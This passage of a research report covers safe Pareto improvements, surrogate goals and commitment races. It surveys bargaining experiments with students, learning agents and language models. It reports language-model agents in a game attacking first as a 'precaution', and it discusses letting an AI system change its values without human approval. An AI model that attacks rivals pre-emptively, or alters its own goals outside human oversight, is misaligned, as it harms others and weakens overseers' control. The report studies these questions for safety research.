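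The likely repair is to make the offer conditional, so that A adds the fallback only if B does not narrow his set in response. B could then gain nothing from the offer by becoming more aggressive. An *Update for readers* attached to the full version of Macé and colleagues' article outlines such a fix, but its author was "not very confident" that it works. According to the agenda, the repair appears straightforward but still needs a formal check. The flaw affects the minimum-payoff guarantee but not the argument for the simpler renegotiation programs, which propose a single improvement and offer nothing if the proposals differ.

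### Two tests for inflated demands

To guard against the moral hazard described in the previous section, DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that a party could require of its partner, using names that he describes as provisional:

- **Participation independence.** The partner makes the same demands as it would have made if the other party had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** The partner makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other party would not take part.

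The previous section described a party that always demands 60% but would have demanded 50% with foreknowledge. That party satisfies only participation independence. B's choice between 5 and 8 units shows how this could happen. He chooses 8 because he expects a fallback, and his program then demands 8 from everyone.

If A's partner satisfies participation independence, A faces the same demand whether or not she joins an SPI, so joining does not weaken her position. When the parties commit simultaneously, renegotiation programs satisfy this condition because neither party can adjust its original program to the other's choice. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, participation independence is enough for each party to prefer taking part.

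The case for foreknowledge independence is less settled, although DiGiovanni says that some researchers consider it important. It helps most clearly when the other side does not use SPIs. Suppose B's expectations have led him to demand 8, but A has an ordinary program that demands 5. They fight, and each gets −10. If B had set his demand as if no fallback existed, they would have split the units equally. But foreknowledge independence is also harder to verify, because it depends on what a party would have chosen under different expectations, which the party's code may not show.

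### The justification gap

Oesterheld has identified a different gap in the case for SPIs. In his model with Conitzer, an SPI is certain to be at least as good for everyone as the default instructions to the representatives. But as DiGiovanni restates the gap, this does not make the SPI better than every other set of instructions the parties could give. In the Demand Game, the SPI gives each country 1 on average. If Aliceland could bind Alice to demand the desert with an army whatever happened, and Bobbesia gave way, Aliceland would get 2. Aliceland has no obvious reason to choose the SPI merely because it is better than a default that Aliceland would not have used.

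One response, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, aims to avoid giving any default special treatment by using renegotiation programs to find an SPI that improves on any program. If Aliceland prefers the aggressive instruction, it can put that instruction inside a renegotiation program and still act just as aggressively against a rival who yields. The renegotiation matters only if Bobbesia has done something incompatible. This largely answers Oesterheld's question about the default, but the case for SPIs then depends on the assumption that nobody punishes participants.

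Oesterheld also considers having an agent adopt a surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments. He worries about someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI system with a surrogate goal in 20 years, and who makes many decisions differently in the meantime because of that plan. Each of those decisions could raise the person's demands before the surrogate goal is in place to limit them.

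### Kovařík's objections and the replies

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann introduced the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which describes the added goal as a honeypot. In 2021, Vojtěch Kovařík set out several objections and said the idea's supporters had already raised most of them.

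He mainly objected that the framing is unrealistic. In the model of SPIs, the parties decide whether to change their representatives' instructions, taking as given how the representatives play. In practice, a party that knows about the SPI may choose a different representative. In the Demand Game, suppose Bob demands the desert a quarter of the time. Without the SPI, Aliceland gets 0.75 on average whether Alice also demands it a quarter of the time or always demands it. With the SPI, Aliceland averages 1 with the cautious Alice and 1.75 with the aggressive one, because a clash no longer leads to war. Both countries therefore have reason to appoint someone aggressive. If they do and the SPI then falls through, every dispute ends in war.

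Oesterheld replied that a party might hire its usual lawyer, and that it may be hard to tell how hawkish different lawyers are. This is plausible for people who rarely negotiate and have little choice of representative, but less so for an AI developer that can train several versions of a system and test how each one bargains. Foreknowledge independence would answer the objection directly, because it requires a party to choose its representative as if the SPI were unavailable. DiGiovanni cites Kovařík's argument as a forerunner of that condition.

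Kovařík also questioned whether choosing an SPI is any easier than choosing an equilibrium of the original game. Oesterheld agreed that in some games it is not. In the division game, for example, if conflict does no harm beyond the lost units, the parties would have nearly as much to argue about as before. But in other games, any SPI that leaves no room for further improvement removes most of the harm from conflict, whichever party it favours. A party facing a doomsday device might then do well to accept whatever SPI its rival proposes.

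A surrogate goal can also weaken its owner's bargaining position if it reduces what the threatener loses by carrying out a threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this with the Nash bargaining solution, which sets the ransom at α(T − C)/2. Here T is the harm to the target if the threatener carries out the threat, C is the threatener's own loss from doing so, and α is the threat's credibility, from 0 to 1. In the warehouse example, T is 10 and C is 1, so a fully credible threat earns a ransom of 4.5. If B loses 0.9 by smashing the glass ball, the ransom rises only to 4.55. If B loses nothing, it rises to 5.

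The cost difference therefore needs to be small, but a threatener who doubts that the surrogate threat will work may need a larger one. DiGiovanni suggests that the target can compensate him for this doubt. Suppose B demands 2 units, as before, and thinks that A's system would give in to a threat against the warehouse 60% of the time but to a threat against the ball only 50% of the time. He will switch to the ball only if smashing it costs him less than 0.4. At that cost, the Nash ransom would be 4.8. So doubts about a surrogate goal do not necessarily make it fail, but they raise the ransom for its owner.

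DiGiovanni notes that A can get this effect without changing the system's goals. A only needs a bargaining policy under which the system gives in to both kinds of threat equally often when B's losses from each are nearly the same. Such a policy would avoid side effects outside the negotiation, though A would still have to convince B that the system will follow it.

### How hasty commitments could rule out SPIs

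An SPI has to be available when conflict breaks out, and a commitment race could rule it out before then. Suppose B rushes to commit to demanding 8 of the 10 units and fighting anyone who refuses, whatever they propose instead. Years later, A offers a renegotiation program. B now sees that it would save them both from −10, but his earlier commitment prevents him from using it.

Even in a hurry, B could make a less crude commitment by binding himself to the same demand and adding that, if it leads to conflict, he will consider outcomes that are better for both parties. The addition does not reduce what B gets if A yields. So in principle a party can commit early and decide later how to handle a clash. But it might commit before it has thought of the addition, or leave it out for fear of looking weak.

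DiGiovanni calls the loss of this option lock-out and distinguishes two ways it can happen. In implementation lock-out, an earlier decision prevents an agent from using an SPI. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans, but they would then have to trust the system to judge when the exception applied.

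In incentive lock-out, the parties can still use an SPI, but at least one no longer wants to. This could happen if a party sets its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal, because others may suspect that it asked for too much and refuse to treat the goal as genuine. If surrogate goals work only when they come before all other bargaining commitments, a party that waits too long may lose the chance to use them.

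This complicates the usual advice to slow a commitment race down. Delay gives the parties time to discover SPIs and avoid rigid demands, but some SPIs may need an early commitment. DiGiovanni also warns that if SPIs are less attractive when one party moves first, moving second could mean losing them. Which commitments the parties should make early therefore depends on the unresolved questions about simultaneous moves and foreknowledge independence.

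DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without special encouragement, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. A system could be highly capable in general but still reason poorly about an unfamiliar kind of bargain, or inherit a commitment from people who had never heard of SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. It plans to compile a checklist of decisions that could rule them out, though DiGiovanni acknowledges that a checklist may not help much if most of the risk comes from the commitment race itself.

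## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Most of the claims so far about who would commit, and to what, come from mathematical models and thought experiments. Researchers have tested a few by letting students, learning agents and language models make binding commitments or bargain under binding rules. The students demanded much less than theory predicts. Whether AI agents would also demand less depends on why the students did.

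### Students with 12 euros to divide

Chlaß and Miettinen ran their experiment with 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each of 16 rounds, proposer A offered responder B a share of 12 euros. If they failed to agree, A got 2 euros and B got nothing. Players kept the same role and never met the same person twice, so they had little reason to build a reputation.

Each student played one of three versions:

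- **Ultimatum.** B sets the smallest offer he will accept, but A does not see it before she makes her offer.
- **One-sided commitment.** A sees B's minimum before she makes her offer. He can raise it afterwards but not lower it.
- **Two-sided commitment.** Both commit to a minimum at the same time and see each other's choice. A then makes her offer.

If players care only about money, A should keep all 12 euros in the ultimatum game, because B gains nothing by refusing. With one-sided commitment, B should instead commit to demanding 10 euros, which leaves A the 2 she would get without a deal.

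The prediction is the same when both players can commit, because A can lose by committing but never gains. If B commits to 7 and A has waited, she offers him 7 and keeps 5. If she has instead committed to 6, no deal is possible and she gets 2.

The table compares these predictions with the payoffs that Chlaß and Miettinen estimated for the end of the experiment, after the players had gained experience. These estimates come from a statistical model, so they can add up to slightly more than 12.

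| Version | Predicted payoffs (A, B) | Estimated payoffs at the end (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 12, 0 | 5.9, 3.6 |
| One-sided commitment | 2, 10 | 5.7, 5.9 |
| Two-sided commitment | 2, 10 | 6.1, 6.0 |

Responders committed to about 6.4 euros on average. The most common choice was exactly half, and none committed to 10. Even the 6.4 average may overstate their demands, because the statistical model treats a commitment of 6 as anything from 6 to 6.99.

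Commitment helped B without measurably lowering A's payoff, because fewer meetings ended in failure. Judging by the late payoffs, about a quarter of meetings in the ultimatum game still ended without a deal. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely with one-sided commitment and 26 points more likely with two-sided commitment, so almost every late meeting produced a deal. Theory had predicted no waste from failed meetings in any version. One reason for the higher agreement rate may be that A no longer had to guess what B would refuse.

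B did not turn his strategic advantage into a higher income than A's. Over all 16 rounds, the two roles earned about the same with one-sided commitment, and A earned 0.35 euros more with two-sided commitment. (The paper's conclusion says that responders did better than proposers when only they could commit, but its results do not show this.)

When both sides could commit, proposers committed even though they had no reason to. By the final rounds, nearly everyone in both roles committed to 5 or 6. Responders asked for about 0.34 euros less than when only they could commit, and proposers ended up with about 0.38 euros more. Commitments that were useless to any one proposer may have helped proposers as a group, because responders had to worry about a clash. This resembles the deterrent that Schelling described.

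### Why responders stopped at half

A general dislike of unequal outcomes does not explain the results by itself. B's position with one-sided commitment is almost a mirror image of A's in the ultimatum game. Yet about 80% of experienced proposers in the ultimatum game claimed more than half, while about 80% of experienced responders with one-sided commitment committed to 5 or 6. Random mistakes do not explain the results either. Players who sometimes err but usually choose what pays better would make smaller commitments as A than as B, but in the final round of the two-sided version, commitments in the two roles were indistinguishable.

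Chlaß and Miettinen find that a better fit comes from a model of reciprocity in which people resent an action that leaves them no chance of getting half, and will give up money to hurt the person responsible. For example, a resentful player might be willing to give up as much as two-thirds of a euro for each euro the other player loses.

In the ultimatum game, A offers B 4 euros and keeps 8. Without a deal, A gets 2 euros and B gets nothing, so refusing would cost B 4 euros and A 6. B is just willing to accept, because his loss would equal two-thirds of hers. With one-sided commitment, suppose B commits to 7 euros, which leaves A with 5. Refusing would cost her 3 euros and him 7. She refuses, because her loss is less than two-thirds of his. If he commits to 6, she can still get half, so she feels no resentment and accepts.

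A can therefore claim 8 euros, but B can safely claim only 6. On this account, B stops at half because A would punish him for asking for more, so a responder with no sense of fairness would make the same commitment.

Chlaß and Miettinen also favour the explanation that people with fewer options than their partner want compensation. They gave the students a questionnaire about moral reasoning. In the ultimatum game, responders who relied more on equality of rights set higher minimums. But several other kinds of moral reasoning were linked to how people bargained, so the questionnaire results do not show which motive matters most.

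### What the students could not do

The experiment reproduces only part of a commitment race. Every commitment was certain to hold, so nobody could gamble that the other side's attempt would fail, as players can in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model. Both players saw all commitments before A made her offer, so nobody could misread a commitment or learn of it too late. An equal split was also an obvious focal point, and a clash cost the players only the money they might have gained.

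The rules of the Jena experiment also fixed when participants could commit, so it could not show whether people would rush to do so. Huck, Müller and Normann (2002) studied the choice of when to commit with two competing firms, where setting capacity early can serve as a commitment.

Chen, Wang and Zong (2024) let responders decide how firmly to commit to a demand. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, each responder chose a minimum offer and a cost of backing down, and the proposer saw both. A responder who demands 6 but sets the cost at 4 would still gain by accepting 5, so the demand is only partly binding. Proposers conceded more when commitments were fully credible, but responders often chose partial commitments.

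Proposers in that experiment could commit too, and the researchers varied whether responders learned of a proposer's commitment before making their own. Responders behaved the same either way. If people ignore a rival's commitment, nobody gains by showing them one first, so the usual motive for a race is missing. But the rival's commitment also doesn't deter them, so they may make a conflicting one.

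The two experiments gave different results on whether the danger of a clash restrains people. In the Jena experiment, responders asked for slightly less when proposers could also commit. The difference may come from the design, since people can't retreat from a clash between irrevocable commitments but can if they have chosen a low cost of backing down.

People can also commit themselves by using a delegate. Chlaß and Miettinen cite an ultimatum experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in which either side could benefit by sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Only one side at a time had this advantage, so the experiment did not test what happens when both send a stubborn delegate.

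### Agents that learn to commit together

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tests artificial agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent announces what it plans to do. After seeing all the announcements, each agent accepts or rejects the combined plan, which becomes binding only if every agent accepts it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this procedure learned to propose cooperation and to accept it. They also learned to cheat when there was no agreement, and to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other agent cheated. Agents trained separately, with no way to commit, learned to cheat each other.

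In a harder game, no single-round plan could help both players. One could gain 2 while the other lost 1, or both could get nothing. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per round.

The method also worked with larger groups. Two to ten agents could pay into a common fund that multiplied the total by 1.5, although each did better by contributing nothing. The agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. Training in this version penalised them for proposing plans that would leave any player worse off than with no agreement. The designers had in effect given every agent the same preference for plans that benefit everyone, which separately built rivals might not share.

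These results support conditional commitments as a way to cooperate, but we can learn little from them about commitment races, because no agent can bind itself alone and so none gains by being first. Most of the games also have an obvious fair solution, such as taking turns, so the agents did not have to settle a dispute over which efficient outcome to choose.

### Programs written by a language model

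Lin and colleagues tested something closer to a program game. They had o4-mini, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, write programs for two agents, alternating between them. On each turn, the model read the other agent's program, wrote a reply, and revised it using error messages and scores from trial games. At the end, the researchers kept the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

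The model's programs quickly found the best outcome in three simple games. In one of these, the right pair of actions gave each player 11, but some mismatches gave each of them -30. The model did worse on a task where two agents had to move around a grid and pick up food together. Its scores varied widely and fell in later revisions, and some of its programs did not run at all.

In the three simple games, both players always received the same payoff, and Lin and colleagues also made the food task fully cooperative. So the players had to find the best outcome but not decide whom it should favour. If the same procedure were used in Chicken, the agent that wrote its program first would probably get the usual first-mover advantage.

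According to Lin and colleagues, the earlier study by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner dealt mainly with simple games and relied on prompting the models, without these repeated revisions.

### Striking first

Conflict between language models is more likely when they have a reason to fear each other. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a game in which each agent repeatedly chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked alone, second best if neither side attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if only the other attacked.

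Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four conditions, 20 with each of four models:

| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents that do not know how long the game will last | 65% |
| The same, with three agents | 81.3% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Two agents that know the game lasts 10 periods | 100% |

With two agents and no known end, nearly all attacks came in the first period. Many agents explained their attack as a precaution against being attacked. The models differed a lot in how often they attacked, but the effects of the three changes held within each model.

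The rush to attack looks like a commitment race, but the incentives differ. An agent that expects an attack does better by attacking too, so fear makes each side more aggressive, whereas in Chicken it can make a driver swerve. The agents also could not bind themselves. Their messages were only promises, which still reduced the number of attacks, perhaps because the agents preferred mutual peace to mutual attack and could reassure each other.

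### When a commitment allows a second thought

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a contract is worth if one party can set it aside, using agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The machine is worthless to anyone else, so once the seller has paid for the work, the buyer can offer almost nothing for the machine. A seller who foresees this will not do the work, and both lose a $4,000 gain they could have shared.

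A contract can help by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruling out a sale at any other price. The buyer will then buy only an adapted machine, and the seller makes $7,000 by adapting it. If the buyer can ignore the option and name a new price, the seller is in the same position as without the contract.

Hoppe and Schmitz had tested four of these arrangements with people in 2011. Yao and colleagues ran 1,440 games and compared how often the seller invested.

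| Arrangement | Pairs of people in which the seller invested | Pairs of AI agents in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| A suggested price that binds nobody | Not tested | 0% |
| A fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| An option, with no other price allowed | 90.9% | 100% |
| An option, but the buyer may name another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The option that the buyer could ignore encouraged many people to invest, perhaps because it shaped both sides' expectations of what they were entitled to. It had no effect on the AI agents, which responded only to whether the contract was binding, exactly as theory predicts for players who care only about money.

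Removing the instruction to maximise profit left investment unchanged in the three arrangements that Yao and colleagues retested, so the agents were not investing only because they had been told to maximise profit. They were also responding to the price, rather than simply recalling that options encourage investment. When the researchers set the price so low that the buyer would purchase even an unadapted machine, investing no longer made sense, and none of the 48 sellers invested.

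The agents also conceded easily. Buyers offered almost nothing, often $0 or $1,000, and in the main study every seller that received such an offer accepted it. A rival that can commit first has the most to gain from agents like these, as in the first step of Kokotajlo's argument. But each of these games had a clear order of moves and essentially one predicted outcome, so the results do not show what the same models would do in Chicken, which has several equilibria.

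### Do AI agents share human norms?

The students' restraint required people to regard certain demands as unfair and to be willing to lose something by refusing them. An AI agent might not share both traits equally. The evidence on language models suggests that they can regard a demand as unfair without being willing to lose something by refusing it.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies of how language models and people play strategic games. In bargaining games, the models tended to make more equal offers than people but reject fewer unfair ones. A population of such agents would be generous to each other, but anyone who committed to an aggressive demand would do well against them, because the threat of refusal that stops B at 6 euros in the reciprocity model would be weaker.

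Many of these studies used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Teo took much of the evidence from their abstracts. Better reasoning may also make agents behave less like people. In one of the studies, by Kitadai and colleagues (2024), agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game than to human behaviour. Yao and colleagues' results with much newer models also suggest this, although the games and instructions differed too much to isolate the effect of reasoning ability.

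Agents without the human norm of fairness would not always have more conflict. In the Jena ultimatum game, the norm probably caused much of the waste, since players who cared only about money would have agreed every time, with A taking everything. When the order of moves makes clear who has to yield, agents without a sense of fairness may reach very unequal agreements but seldom fight.

The norm is more useful when both parties have to choose at once, as in the division game, because it gives them a reason to expect a 5/5 split and the payoffs alone do not. AI agents could learn from human writing to expect the same split without caring about fairness, but this would help less where people disagree about what is fair. Stastny and colleagues' agents, for example, clashed when trained on different standards of fairness.

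There is also some evidence that language models are worse than people at choosing between equilibria. Teo cites a study by Akata and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 and other models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination, including the battle of the sexes, which has the same structure as the choice between Bach and Stravinsky described earlier. People may also have different expectations when they deal with an AI agent. In another study that Teo cites, people made choices closer to the equilibrium when they thought they were playing language models.

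### Tests still to come

None of these experiments puts AI agents in a commitment race or gives them a surrogate goal. A direct test could have two language models play Chicken, let each lock in its move at any time, and reveal each lock to the other only after a delay. Varying the delay would show whether the models commit sooner when they have less chance to see what the other has done. Letting them add conditions to their commitments would show whether they choose safer ways to commit.

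In related work, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models make commitments that would rule out an SPI. According to DiGiovanni, the researchers will look for models that recommend such commitments, fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help, or commit in a high-stakes situation without first using the time and tools they have to look for alternatives. Other tests will check whether models can recognise an SPI from a definition and whether they are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.

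The researchers plan to start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more elaborate simulations. They also want to see whether simple measures help, such as giving a model written material about SPIs before it negotiates.

DiGiovanni reports that the group has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. He describes this as anecdotal and adds that the models help with some conceptual tasks. Poor reasoning about SPIs could lead a model to reject one by mistake, but the remark does not show how often this would happen in a negotiation. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and says it is unclear how well results from current systems will apply to future ones.
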